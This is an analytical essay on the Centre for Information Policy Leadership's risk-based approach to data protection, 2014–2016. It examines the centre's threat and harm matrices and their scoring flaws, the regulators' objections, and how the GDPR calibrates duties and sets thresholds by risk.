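# The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's risk-based approach to data protection and its influence on AI regulation

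## CIPL and its Privacy Risk Framework Project, 2014 to 2016

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (CIPL) is a privacy and data policy think tank with offices in Washington, Brussels and London. From 2014 to 2016 it ran the Privacy Risk Framework Project, a series of workshops and papers on how organisations should comply with privacy law. CIPL argued for a risk-based approach to data protection, in which organisations match their efforts to the risk that their use of personal data poses to people. A company that trades in health records would have to do more than a shop that keeps a list of delivery addresses. The EU wrote a version of this approach into its main privacy law in 2016, and CIPL later argued for applying it to the regulation of artificial intelligence.

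CIPL is based in the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. According to CIPL's *Who We Are*, the firm, then called Hunton & Williams, founded it in 2001 with a group of leading companies. The firm subsidises CIPL's work and the members pay for the rest. In 2024, CIPL said it had more than 85 member companies. Members can work on policy questions with regulators, governments and academics through white papers, workshops, retreats and delegation visits to regulators' offices. People also move between the regulators and CIPL. In July 2025, CIPL reported in the press release *Centre for Information Policy Leadership Announces Agreement with Stephen Almond to Join* (2025) that it had hired a serving executive director of the UK's data protection regulator to work from the firm's London office.

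These arrangements give CIPL unusual access to regulators and an interest in the outcome. Its members pay to comply with privacy rules, so a rule that lets them do less where the risk is low saves them money. CIPL's argument may still be right, but its statements about how widely others share its views need checking against other evidence.

### Data protection law in 2014

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, such as a bank with its customers' accounts or an employer with its payroll. "Processing" covers nearly everything done with data, from collection to deletion. A controller needs a legal ground for processing, such as the person's consent or a "legitimate interest" of its own that the person's interests do not outweigh.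 It must collect data for a stated purpose and not reuse them for an incompatible one, keep them accurate and secure, and tell people what it is doing with them. People also have rights against the controller, such as the right to see their data and have errors corrected.

A data protection authority is the public regulator that enforces these rules. It handles complaints, investigates controllers and publishes guidance. France has the Commission nationale de l'informatique et des libertés (CNIL), and Britain has the Information Commissioner's Office. In 2014 the EU's national authorities issued joint opinions through the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body.

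When CIPL's project began, the data protection law in force in the EU was the Data Protection Directive of 1995. Member states implemented the directive through their own legislation, so the details differed from country to country. In 2012 the European Commission proposed replacing it with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which would apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament had settled its version by March 2014, while the member states' governments were still negotiating theirs in the Council. The EU adopted the final text on 27 April 2016, and it became applicable on 25 May 2018. The GDPR has 99 articles, compared with 34 in the directive, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. CIPL's project began while the wording was still being negotiated and ended as the authorities were deciding how to interpret it.

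In 2024 the EU adopted the AI Act, a separate law on artificial intelligence systems. It bans some uses of AI, imposes heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and imposes light duties or none on most others.

### The problem and its background

Privacy principles are abstract, and the 1995 directive required controllers to provide "appropriate safeguards", take "reasonable steps" and adopt "necessary measures". Someone in each organisation had to decide what those words meant for a particular database. CIPL's stated aim in the project's first paper, *A Risk-based Approach to Privacy* (2014), was to close the gap between such principles and "compliance on the ground". CIPL had in mind engineers, data scientists and clinicians, who make many of the decisions that affect privacy but seldom know the law.

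Regulators had more to supervise, with budgets that were limited and in places shrinking. CIPL proposed that they be "Selective to be Effective" and concentrate on serious cases. British regulators of workplace safety, food hygiene, trading standards and pollution already worked this way, and an annex to the paper lists their schemes. Richard Thomas, who was the UK's Information Commissioner from 2002 to 2009 and later CIPL's global strategy advisor, liked to illustrate the point with privacy notices. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) reported that at one of its conferences in 2014 he described companies slipping joke conditions into their notices, with more than 7,000 customers agreeing to surrender their immortal souls. Thomas used the phrase "bureaucracy of data protection" for work like this, which satisfies a rule without protecting anyone.

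But a regulator can only choose the serious cases if it can measure seriousness, and CIPL found the largest gap here. "But from what exactly are people being protected?" it asked at the start of the June 2014 paper. Many laws required organisations to carry out privacy impact assessments, documented studies of what a new system might do to people's privacy, without specifying which impacts to look for. People also used the word "risk" loosely. It might mean the chance that a laptop goes missing or the chance that a thief empties a customer's account, though losing an encrypted laptop need not lead to theft. The legal answer to CIPL's question is that data protection is a fundamental right in the EU and the law protects people from violations of it. CIPL accepted the right but thought this answer was no longer sufficient, because it doesn't help a controller with forty projects decide which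 to examine first.

The project grew out of about five years of work by CIPL on accountability, meaning an organisation's duty to put effective compliance measures in place and to be able to demonstrate them. CIPL had a standard list of what an accountability programme contains: a data protection officer, policies, training, oversight, verification, redress and risk management. Risk management determines how much of everything else an organisation needs, but it had the least agreed method. The law firm Hunton & Williams, in its announcement of the June paper, described the project as the next phase of the accountability work.

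CIPL's people had been promoting the idea to lawmakers before the project began. In a webinar that Hunton & Williams (2013) reported in June of that year, Thomas recommended a risk-based framework for the proposed GDPR, aimed at the businesses that present the greatest risks. CIPL was more reserved in its June 2014 paper, where it wrote that it was concerned with applying existing law and that one might consider new legislation in the longer term.

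### Forerunners

CIPL did not invent the risk-based approach, nor did it claim to. *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014), the project's second paper, devotes several pages to laws and official guidance that already relied on it. Three provisions of the 1995 directive did so. The directive required security "appropriate to the risks represented by the processing", and it required member states to arrange prior checks on processing likely to present specific risks to people's rights and freedoms. Its legitimate-interest ground required the controller to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned.

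The closest forerunner is the method for managing privacy risks that the CNIL published in France and revised in 2012. Its users rate each risk for severity and likelihood, then place it on a map. They must avoid or reduce a risk that scores high on both, and may accept one that scores low on both. The CNIL also classified the damage people might suffer as physical, material or moral. In the passages CIPL quotes, though, the CNIL uses the vocabulary of information security. Likelihood depends on the vulnerabilities of equipment and the capabilities of whoever might exploit them. CIPL gave more weight to a controller's own deliberate uses of data, which security measures do not prevent, such as drawing unfair inferences about its customers.

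A year after the French revision, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised its privacy guidelines to "implement a risk-based approach". The original guidelines, from 1980, had shaped laws around the world. Under the new text, controllers should base their safeguards on a privacy risk assessment, and they need to notify people of a security breach only if it is likely to affect them adversely. The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum had already made "preventing harm" the first of its nine privacy principles in 2005.

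ICDP (2014), an industry coalition on data protection, also lobbied for a risk-based GDPR in May 2014, citing in support Peter Hustinx, the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees how EU institutions handle data. On 30 May the Article 29 Working Party adopted a statement supporting the approach and calling it "not a new concept". All this precedent suited CIPL's purpose, since an established practice is easier to recommend to cautious regulators than a new one. It also makes later provisions on risk harder to trace to CIPL in particular.

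### Workshops and papers

CIPL launched the project in January 2014. On 20 March more than 50 privacy experts, company representatives and regulators met in Paris to discuss a first paper, and CIPL published the revised version on 19 June. The paper contains a draft matrix, marked "to be evaluated", for scoring harms by likelihood and seriousness. It closes with several pages of open questions, including who decides what counts as harm and whether the people affected should have a say in the assessment or a right to object to its result.

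The second workshop took place in Brussels on 18 November 2014. Bojana Bellamy, CIPL's president, opened it with Fred Cate, an American law professor and CIPL's senior policy advisor, who had worked on the draft of the second paper. According to Hunton & Williams, the morning panel included Hustinx, Julie Brill of the US Federal Trade Commission, and representatives of the CNIL and MasterCard. Acxiom, Apple, Google, Nokia and Accenture then described how companies assess privacy risks, and Thomas discussed enforcement with officials from the Dutch, Italian, British and Polish authorities. Although CIPL had set legislation aside in its June paper, the workshop also covered the draft GDPR. Over lunch Luca De Matteis, who represented Italy's presidency of the Council and was one of the people handling the draft, explained how the Council meant to build the risk-based approach into it.

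CIPL printed an attendance list of 73 people. A dozen came from European data protection authorities, counting Hustinx's office, and Google and Microsoft sent three each. A few were academics, and none came from a digital rights or civil liberties group. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not attribute it to anyone, so there is no way to tell which regulators agreed with what. CIPL took sole responsibility for the resulting paper, which is dated 23 November, five days after the meeting. The paper described a "growing consensus" around risk management. The official documents it quotes do show wide interest in the subject, but the workshop adds little evidence of a consensus, given who attended.

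Hunton & Williams reported in a post of 16 December 2014 that Thomas had presented the project to the OECD's working party on security and privacy in the digital economy. He asked the working party to help build an international consensus on how to classify harms and benefits. Civil society participants feared that a risk-based approach could weaken fundamental rights. Thomas replied that risk management does not alter rights or obligations, but a meeting report is not enough to assess that claim. The working party agreed that the OECD's staff should do more work on privacy risk in 2015 and 2016.

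By February 2015 the law firm was advertising the project as CIPL's flagship in *Privacy at the Crossroads Series* (2015), an invitation to a London roundtable on the project and the draft GDPR. On 16 February 2016, CIPL circulated a discussion draft that applied the argument to big data, the large collections of information that organisations gather from phones, sensors and online activity and mine for patterns. CIPL's *The Role of Risk Management* (2016) argues against relying on notice and consent because nobody can describe in advance a use that nobody has thought of yet, and because many organisations holding the data never deal with the people it describes. Data protection would therefore have to rely more on assessing the risk of each use. CIPL reported little progress on the central problem, writing that after almost fifty years of data protection law, scholars, legislators and organisations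 still lacked a clear understanding of the underlying harms.

In 2016 CIPL quoted *Risk management in data protection* (2015) as outside support. The editorial had appeared in May 2015 in *International Data Privacy Law*, an Oxford University Press journal. The journal's editors, Christopher Kuner, Cate and three colleagues, wrote that they "applaud the attention being given to risk management". Cate was also an adviser to CIPL, whose work the editorial favoured. CIPL listed him as an author in a footnote but did not mention there that he was its adviser.

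The wording also overlaps. CIPL credited the journal's editors with the remark that privacy risk management "is still a developing field" without the accepted tools of other areas, and with a passage on the opportunity and the challenge this presents. Both appear almost word for word in CIPL's own November 2014 paper. CIPL was therefore quoting itself on these points, although the support of the four other scholars who signed the editorial carries some weight.

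In March 2016, with the GDPR's text agreed, CIPL began a separate, larger project on how to interpret and implement the regulation. CIPL (2016) reported that over 70 companies were taking part. The Article 29 Working Party had announced which parts of the regulation it would write guidance on first, including "high risk" processing, and CIPL timed its papers to inform that guidance. CIPL published a paper on data protection officers on 17 November 2016 and one on cooperation between national authorities on 30 November.

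The third, *Risk, High Risk, Risk Assessments and Data Protection Impact Assessments*, dated 21 December 2016, took up the subject of the Privacy Risk Framework Project. It built on the three earlier risk papers and turned their general argument into recommendations on particular articles of the GDPR. CIPL conceded that the privacy field still had no agreed definition of "risk". It returned to the matrix of June 2014 to show how one might list and score the harms.

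## How the project proposed to measure privacy risk

CIPL's method first separates threats from harms. In June 2014 CIPL defined a harm as any damage, injury or negative impact that the processing of personal data may cause to a person. This includes damage to someone's body, finances, reputation or peace of mind, and the denial of a fundamental right. A threat is a feature of the processing that could lead to a harm. The theft of a laptop full of customer files is a threat, and the identity theft that may follow is a harm. The risk depends on how likely the identity theft is and how serious it would be for the customer.

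CIPL had no formal definition of "risk" at this stage. Its working test treated a risk as significant if a particular threat was significantly likely to lead to a particular harm, and that harm would be significantly serious. Five months later, CIPL criticised the European Parliament's draft of the GDPR for using "risks" loosely to mean something like "threats". Regulators who confuse risks with threats may put their effort into threats that rarely cause harm.

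### The lists of threats and harms

CIPL's June paper lists seven threats. A controller might collect more data than it can justify, or keep and use data that are wrong or out of date. It might use data in a way people would not reasonably expect, use them in an unusual way that any reasonable person would object to, or draw an inference that it cannot objectively defend. Someone might lose or steal the data, or might access, share or publish them without justification. CIPL thought the use of data, including their disclosure, arguably posed the greatest threat. It also held that neither a notice nor "apparent consent" could by itself justify an unusual use.

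The harms fall into three classes.

| Class | Harms in the June 2014 list |
|---|---|
| Tangible damage | Bodily harm; loss of liberty or freedom of movement; damage to earning power; other significant economic damage, for example from identity theft |
| Intangible distress | Detriment from monitoring or exposure; a chilling effect on speech or association; damage to reputation; fear, embarrassment or anxiety; unacceptable intrusion into private life; discrimination or stigmatisation |
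| Societal harm | Damage to democratic institutions, such as excessive police power; loss of social trust |

CIPL's definition of harm covers only individuals. CIPL left open whether organisations could or should also assess harm to society, which it expected to occur mostly where governments use information that businesses have gathered.

### The two draft matrices

An annex to the CIPL paper contains two forms for linking threats to harms. The detailed form has a column for each of the seven threats and a row for each of the twelve harms. In every cell, the assessor answers two questions, "how likely?" and "how serious?". A single project therefore requires 168 answers across 84 cells, although CIPL worried in the same paper about replacing one bureaucracy with another. CIPL provided no scale for the answers and no rule for combining them.

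The short form is more manageable, with three columns of threats and eleven rows of harms. The threats are unjustifiable collection, inappropriate use (which includes inaccurate data) and security breach. Excessive state power and loss of social trust are listed under intangible distress, and there is no row for damage to reputation. For each harm, the assessor ranks likelihood and seriousness from 1 to 10 in each column, giving a total of up to 300.

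CIPL did not say how to combine the two ranks, but the stated maximum of 300 suggests multiplication, because three columns of 10 × 10 make 300, while adding all six ranks would give at most 60. *Critical risk identification in construction projects using 2D and 3D risk matrices* describes multiplying probability by impact as the traditional way to score a risk matrix.

For example, a fitness app might calculate a health score for each user and sell the scores to insurers. The table's discrimination row is filled in for this app with invented numbers.

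| | Collection | Inappropriate use | Security breach | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company sells the scores | 3 × 4 = 12 | 7 × 8 = 56 | 2 × 9 = 18 | 86 |
| The company stops selling them | 3 × 4 = 12 | 2 × 8 = 16 | 2 × 9 = 18 | 46 |

Most of the risk comes from the company's own business model, not hackers. Ending the sales makes discrimination less likely, but its seriousness stays at 8 because anyone who still loses affordable insurance is harmed just as much. CIPL wanted a second assessment like this after every set of safeguards. The remaining 46 points are the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether to accept it.

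### Weaknesses in the scoring

Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a rare but grave harm (2 × 10) the same score of 20 as a slight but very frequent one (10 × 2), even though they call for different responses. The CNIL's map, which CIPL praised in November 2014, shows them separately. The CNIL tells controllers to concentrate on prevention when a risk is grave but unlikely, and to make the event less frequent and concentrate on recovery when the risk is slight but likely.

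The ranks on CIPL's form only put harms in order, so equal totals don't show that two risks are equally serious. They would if the ranks measured real quantities. For example, a one-in-five chance of losing €1,000 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of €200. Multiplying CIPL's ranks treats a harm ranked 10 as exactly five times as bad as a harm ranked 2, which is absurd if 10 stands for a death and 2 for an embarrassing advertisement. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this among 24 faults of risk matrices. Krisper points out that people readily multiply ratings such as "high" and "moderate" once they have numbers attached, though nobody would try to multiply the words themselves.

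Such scoring can also put risks in the wrong order. Krisper repeats an example from Louis Anthony Cox's earlier work on a US military standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. The standard's matrix rates the small, frequent leak medium and the weekly leak high, though the frequent leak spills 52.5 pounds a week. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that typical matrices can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases fewer than one in ten. They do worst when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare harms severe, and can then lead to worse decisions than chance. Privacy harms plausibly follow that pattern, since many people receive intrusive advertisements and very few are assaulted because a company leaked their address.

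CIPL's short form adds three columns together, so a harm that arises in only one of them can never score more than 100. A certain and catastrophic misuse of data would score 100, while a middling 6 × 6 in every column would score 108. The instructions also require the assessor to base each rank on the highest score for any component of a column. Suppose that inaccurate data are very likely to cause a trivial harm (9 × 2) and an indefensible inference is unlikely to cause a grave one (2 × 9). Each threat scores 18 by itself, but an assessor who followed the instructions literally would take the 9 for likelihood from one and the 9 for seriousness from the other, giving the column a score of 81.

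Krisper proposes replacing the ranks with estimates of real quantities and their uncertainty. His research group is building a tool that does this, so he has a stake in this approach. The method suits financial loss, where a bank can count fraud cases after a breach. It is much harder to apply to embarrassment or a chilling effect on speech, which have no natural unit. CIPL did ask for "as much hard data and evidence as possible", and suggested complaints, surveys and industry norms as sources.

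These criticisms weaken the totals much more than the lists. CIPL hoped the forms would at least get organisations to think about their effects on people. A fitness company that worked honestly through the row on discrimination would have to write down that insurers might turn its users away, and the number 86 would add little to that information.

Other organisations have since had the same problem. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed an AI company that multiplies scores for likelihood, severity and observability to get a total from 1 to 64. It gave the company 0% for defining its method precisely, because it was not clear how the company arrived at those scores. In 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which had replaced the Article 29 Working Party, issued a template for assessing the impact of data processing. *The Illusion of Assurance* (2026), a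 critique of the template, objects that it still relies heavily on subjective, qualitative judgement.

### The reasonable person

To keep the scores from depending on individual feelings, CIPL proposed to measure the harm to a "reasonable man or woman in this context", setting aside anyone's unusual sensitivities. It compared this with the way tort law, the law of civil wrongs, "ignores the 'egg-shell skull'". The comparison is only partly right. English and American courts do consider an ordinary person when they decide whether the defendant should have foreseen any injury, but the eggshell-skull rule then makes the wrongdoer pay for the whole injury, even if a sturdier victim would have been hurt less.

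The standard appeals to a controller that designs a system for a million strangers and cannot ask each of them what would upset them. But it can understate the risk to people whose circumstances are unusual. If a shop's customer list leaks, most customers will find it a nuisance, and an assessor who pictures an average customer will rank bodily harm among the least likely outcomes. Yet the leak could be fatal for a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner and whose address is on the list.

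CIPL's text gives two grounds for counting the harm to a woman in hiding. The test refers to the reasonable person "in this context", and any reasonable person in her position would share her fear, so it is not an unusual sensitivity. CIPL also wrote that the scores should reflect the prospect of serious harm to a few people. A women's refuge would easily reach the right answer on either ground, because it knows who its residents are. The shop doesn't know which of its customers are hiding, so its score depends on which likelihood it ranks. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one customer in 10,000 is in hiding. A leak of a million addresses then exposes 100 such people. If the shop ranks the chance that a given customer comes to bodily harm, it might write 1 × 10 = 10. If it ranks the chance that at least one of them does, it might write 9 × 10 = 90. CIPL did not specify which to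 use.

By December 2016, CIPL had listed the processing of vulnerable people's data, such as children's, among activities that may indicate risk. This helps when a controller knows it is dealing with vulnerable people, but the shop in the example does not know that.

### Who decides that a risk is significant

A risk score has no effect until someone sets the threshold at which a risk counts as significant and the controller must act. CIPL let each business set its own threshold, subject to any guidance from its regulator, reasoning that businesses "will have different degrees of risk aversion". The fitness company's score of 86 would count as significant if the company set the threshold at 80, but not at 100.

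Letting each company set the acceptable level of risk is the weakest part of the proposal. A company's appetite for risk is a sensible guide when the company bears the loss, as with an investment, but here the users bear the loss and the company earns the money, so it has a reason to set the level high. CIPL did include some checks. A business would have to show how it reached its judgement, and the regulator could disagree with the result even if the process was sound. CIPL expected much heavier penalties for companies whose assessments were missing or plainly inadequate. It also suggested that regulators might publish a score above which a given activity counts as significant.

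That last suggestion needs a common scale, because a regulator cannot set a score that means the same thing for every company if each one scores in its own way. CIPL later opposed such a scale. In December 2016 it wanted authorities and industry to agree on a shared list of threats and harms, but not to make any "weighting or scoring methodology" uniform across organisations. CIPL was also wary of giving the people affected a larger part in the decision. Under the GDPR, controllers must seek those people's views "where appropriate", and CIPL warned that for private companies this might expose commercial secrets.

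### Benefits and reticence risk

Neither matrix has a column for benefits, so the assessor weighs them separately. In June 2014 CIPL said that the controller must identify and articulate the benefits, justify them by external criteria and judge that they outweigh the risk. The benefits may go to the individual, a group or society, as with medical research. CIPL doubted that benefits to the business alone could outweigh a significant risk to individuals unless the business first reduced that risk. Revenue from selling health scores would not have been enough to justify the fitness company's 86 points.

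In November 2014 CIPL added the risk of leaving data unused, which it called reticence risk. Its example was the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Mobile phone records show where people travel, so researchers could have used them to predict where the disease would break out next and direct scarce help there. CIPL quoted *The Economist*, which reported that the phone companies had not released the records despite months of talks. The companies had no common framework for sharing the data and did not know what regulators would allow.

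The example shows that caution can also harm people, and a method that counted only the harms of processing would miss this. It is also an unusually favourable case for CIPL's argument, because it weighs a deadly epidemic against the use of anonymised records. CIPL did not estimate how much the records would have improved the response, or how likely it was that someone could identify the people in them. In February 2016 CIPL itself cited research showing that date of birth, sex and postcode are enough to single out 87 per cent of Americans, so "anonymised" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. The stakes are also much lower in everyday cases. CIPL's examples of lost benefits in December 2016 included websites being unable to offer to store a customer's payment card.

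Including reticence risk can also lead to double counting. If a controller counts the lives saved by using phone records as a benefit, and the deaths from not using them as a risk, it counts the same people twice. CIPL replied in December 2016 that reticence risk includes not only the missing benefit but also any additional harm that inaction causes. A controller can fairly count that additional harm, but only if it doesn't count the lost benefit again.

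### What changed by December 2016

CIPL's December 2016 paper revised the lists, adding loss of autonomy, curtailed personal choice and "deprivation of control over personal data" to the intangible harms. Counting loss of control as a harm blurs the distinction between threats and harms, since a person loses control of the data as soon as a thief has them. Yet CIPL maintained elsewhere in the paper that a breach does not necessarily lead to harm. The paper also narrowed "discrimination" to "unlawful discrimination", although the GDPR's own list of examples has no such qualifier. Where the law lets insurers set prices by health, the fitness company could now leave the discrimination row empty and would have to record the damage as financial loss. The lists were still unsettled years later, and *What could possibly go wrong?* (Kloza, D'hulst and Aouadi, 2025) returned to the question of how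 to classify and identify risks to people's rights under EU data protection law.

CIPL also gave benefits more weight. Its December list, like the February 2016 draft, puts benefits to the organisation, such as attracting customers and delivering goods more efficiently, beside those to individuals and society. The list does not repeat the 2014 doubt about benefits to the business alone, though CIPL did say that preserving benefits must not have a disproportionate effect on individuals. The GDPR supports counting a company's interests, because it lets controllers rely on their own "legitimate interests". But CIPL went further, writing that the same risk "may be scored differently" depending on the size of the benefit. Once the benefit has changed the risk score, a reader of the assessment can no longer see how much risk the company accepted or for what benefit.

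CIPL also came to give consent more weight. In 2014 it held that apparent consent could not by itself justify an unusual use of data, but in 2016 it wrote that valid consent could indicate, in appropriate contexts, that a person had agreed to the corresponding risk.

CIPL gave societal harm a smaller role over time. It was one of three classes of harm in June 2014, but in February 2016 CIPL included it only "potentially". By December 2016 organisations "should not be expected to consider societal harms" at all, although they could if they wished. CIPL reasoned that the GDPR does not require it and that a company would struggle to define and measure such harm. Any assessment of it would have to start from concrete risks to individuals. CIPL still acknowledged that societal harm exists and added a new source of it, businesses so dominant that they can impose their values on society.

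Harm to society is hard to measure, but so are benefits to society, which CIPL said all risk assessments must consider. A company could therefore count better medical research as a benefit of its project and leave out a loss of public trust in medicine. CIPL came close to conceding this point when it observed that EU law already takes the public's interest into account when weighing legitimate interests, and that harm to society "may logically also be considered". It still recommended against any general expectation that organisations consider such harm.

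## What it means to calibrate legal duties to risk

People who call a law "risk-based" may mean any of three things. The first is calibration, where the duty always applies but controllers must do more to meet it when the risk is higher. Every controller must keep data secure, for example, but a hospital needs stronger security than a chess club. The second is a threshold, where the duty applies only when the risk is high enough, so a controller might have to report a serious leak but not a trivial one. The third is replacement, where lawmakers drop a fixed duty, such as the duty to collect data only for a stated purpose, and instead require the controller to assess the risk and act on the result.

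CIPL defends calibrating legal duties to risk. In November 2014 it wrote that risk management "does not alter rights or obligations". But the same paper lists, as examples of good precedent, security breach laws in Europe, Australia, the United States and elsewhere, under which there is often no duty to give notice if the risk is below a threshold. In December 2016 CIPL wrote that lower-risk processing "may generally result in fewer compliance obligations", which is hard to reconcile with its 2014 statement.

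CIPL left open the possibility that a risk-based approach would later replace some legal rules. Paragraph 41 of its June 2014 paper mentions future legislation that would adopt such an approach "in preference to some more rigid and prescriptive" one, but only if calibration proved effective. CIPL did not name the rules it had in mind. The suggestion is tentative, but it gave critics some reason to fear that calibration was a first step toward replacing them.

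### CIPL's argument and the objections to it

CIPL's case for calibration starts from the scarcity of time and money. Regulators depend on public budgets, but a company sets its own compliance budget and can raise it if the law demands more. Scarcity is therefore a good reason for a regulator to choose which cases to investigate, but it doesn't show that controllers should do less. CIPL acknowledged in December 2016 that a regulator may have to act on an individual's complaint whatever the risk.

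The next premise is that harms differ in likelihood and severity. Nobody disputes this, but the problems with CIPL's matrix show how hard the differences are to measure. A controller can also violate someone's rights without causing measurable damage. An employer that secretly reads an employee's private messages and never acts on them has invaded her privacy, even if she never finds out. CIPL's list of harms includes unacceptable intrusion, so an assessor could record the case but would still have to decide how many points to give it.

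CIPL concludes from these premises that spreading effort evenly prevents less harm than matching it to risk. Suppose a company has 100 hours of staff time for two databases, one of health records and one of delivery addresses. Each of the first 60 hours spent on the health records prevents ten units of expected harm, and further hours prevent none. Each hour spent on the addresses prevents one unit.

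| How the company spends its time | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| 50 hours on health records, 50 on addresses | 500 + 50 = 550 |
| 60 hours on health records, 40 on addresses | 600 + 40 = 640 |
| 50 hours on health records, none on addresses | 500 + 0 = 500 |

Calibration protects people better if the company moves its hours to where they do more good, but worse if it treats the address list's low risk as a reason to halve its budget. CIPL promised better outcomes for individuals, but it also saw an advantage in letting organisations take protective measures "only to the extent necessary". The approach does not oblige a company to use the hours it saves on riskier data.

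CIPL also relies on controllers knowing their own processing best. It wanted companies to decide for themselves, "using their best judgement", whether their processing was extensive or systematic enough to count as high-risk. A controller does know its own systems better than a regulator, but it may know much less about the people in its database. It also has a financial reason to rate the risk low, the same one it has to set a high threshold. The regulator may reject the controller's reasoning, but this safeguard weakens as regulators examine fewer cases, and CIPL's argument starts from the premise that they can examine only a few.

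### The regulators' answer

The Article 29 Working Party gave its view three weeks before CIPL published its first paper, in *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection* (2014), so it was responding to a wider debate. It supported a risk-based approach but objected that people were "increasingly and wrongly" presenting it as an alternative to established rights and principles.

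The authorities accepted that compliance measures can vary with risk, but rejected risk as a replacement for rights and principles. Controllers must respect people's rights to see, correct and erase their data, and to object to its use, whatever the level of risk. Principles such as purpose limitation and accuracy also stay the same, although the authorities called them "inherently scalable" because the 1995 directive already used words like "adequate" and "reasonable". This weakens CIPL's complaint about uniform effort, which the law had never required. The measures that can vary include impact assessments, security measures and the form of a controller's records. The authorities also accepted that small, simple and low-risk processing may not need every accountability measure.

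CIPL used the statement selectively. The executive summary of its November 2014 paper quotes the authorities' phrase "scalable and proportionate approach to compliance" but omits their complaint, earlier in the same sentence, that people misrepresent the approach. CIPL's parent law firm, Hunton, told its readers that the statement confirmed the authorities' "general support".

The authorities also wanted risk assessments to include effects on society, such as a loss of social trust. By 2016, CIPL had come to think that organisations should not have to consider such effects. The authorities held that a controller's legitimate interest is "not relevant to the assessment of the risks" and belongs in the separate test of whether the processing is lawful, whereas CIPL in 2016 let the size of the benefit change the risk score.

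Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, who chaired both the Working Party and the French authority, told a French parliamentary commission that relying too heavily on a risk-based approach could undermine fundamental rights, according to the lawyer Winston Maxwell. She thought risk analysis was useful for allocating resources but should not affect the rights themselves. CIPL said much the same, so the disagreement is about whether controllers can, in practice, use risk analysis to allocate resources without affecting people's rights.

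### Whether scaling compliance also scales the right

A right is only useful if the controller has done the work that lets people exercise it. The Working Party itself called documentation indispensable for the exercise of rights. If a retailer rates its marketing data as low-risk and keeps poor records of where the data are, it may find only half of a customer's data when she asks for a copy. She then gets less from her right of access than a hospital patient does, although the right is equally strong in law.

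In *The 'Risk Revolution' in EU Data Protection Law: We Can't Have Our Cake and Eat It, Too* (2017), the Dutch legal scholar Claudia Quelle doubted that lawmakers could let risk shape what controllers have to do while leaving their legal obligations unchanged. In *Enhancing Compliance under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2018), she saw a possible benefit, because controllers who think about the real effects on people may do more than tick boxes. The danger is that the law then relies on controllers to work out what good compliance means.

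A more basic objection is that risks and rights call for different kinds of judgement. A risk assessor asks how likely an event is and how bad it would be, and may accept a small chance of it in return for a benefit, whereas a court asks whether an interference with a right has a legal basis and is necessary and proportionate. A hidden camera in a changing room violates the rights of the people it films, however unlikely anyone is to watch the recording. Niels van Dijk, Raphaël Gellert and Kjetil Rommetveit examined how risks and rights are combined in *A risk to a right?* (2016). Böröcz, in *Risk to the Right to the Protection of Personal Data* (2016), pointed out that the GDPR uses the word "risk" in many provisions without explaining what a risk to a right is or how to assess one.

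Gellert thought the two were closer than this contrast implies. In *Understanding the notion of risk in the GDPR* (2018), he interpreted risk in the regulation as "compliance risk", meaning that the less a controller complies, the worse the consequences for people's rights. On this reading, a controller reduces risk by obeying the law, so low risk doesn't permit it to disobey. But the reading is circular if the controller also uses risk to decide how much compliance is enough.

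Calibration does the least damage where the law specifies the result a controller must achieve. Under the GDPR, every controller normally has one month to answer a request for access. A retailer that keeps poor records may save money, but it breaks the law if it misses the deadline or leaves out half the data. For security, however, the GDPR requires only measures "appropriate to the risk". A controller that underestimates the risk therefore also underestimates its duty, and it may not discover the mistake until someone steals the data.

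### What the GDPR enacted

The GDPR uses both calibration and thresholds. *The Concept of "Risk" in the GDPR* (Efroni, Mischau and colleagues, 2019) lists the regulation's explicit and implicit references to risk in a long table, but the main duties are in seven articles.

Three of them calibrate. Article 24 requires every controller to take appropriate measures to comply and to be able to demonstrate it, taking account of the likelihood and severity of the risks. Article 25 applies the same reasoning to the design of systems, and Article 32 to security. The remaining four set thresholds:

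- Under Article 33, a controller must report a breach to the regulator, where feasible within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people.
- Under Article 34, it must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to result in a high risk to them.
- Under Article 35, it must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before processing that is likely to result in a high risk.
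- Under Article 36, it must consult the regulator before it starts if the DPIA shows a high risk that it cannot reduce.

The word "unless" in Article 33 makes reporting the default, so a controller that doesn't know how serious a breach is must report it. CIPL's December 2016 summary reversed this default by describing a duty to report "if a breach results in a risk".

Individuals' rights have no general risk threshold, but they do have limits, some of which depend on how serious the case is. A controller may refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, and the protection against fully automated decisions covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. But a controller can't refuse to show someone her data on the ground that the data are harmless.

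The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Risk based approach* advises organisations to judge their risk by the complexity and scale of the processing and the sensitivity of the data. A hospital's patient records rank far above a chess club's mailing list on all three.

| Rule | Chess club's mailing list | Hospital's patient records |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance measures and design (Articles 24 and 25) | A short policy, and no data beyond names and email addresses | Training, audits and limits on which staff can open which records |
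| Security (Article 32) | A strong password that few people know | Encryption, backups and a log of every access |
| Reporting a breach to the regulator (Article 33) | Probably not, if one member receives the list by mistake and deletes it | Yes, if a thief takes readable records |
| Telling the people affected (Article 34) | No, in the same case | Yes, in the same case |
| DPIA (Article 35) | No | Yes |
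| Consulting the regulator first (Article 36) | No | Only if a high risk remains after safeguards |
| Rights to see data and correct errors | In full | In full |

The table would look different if the club were a support group for people with HIV. The group would still hold only a few dozen names and email addresses, perhaps in the same software, but a member who put the addresses in the wrong field of an email could reveal everyone's diagnosis to everyone else. The group would need better security than the chess club and would probably have to report such a mistake to the regulator and its members. CIPL was right that the context of processing matters as much as the kind of file.

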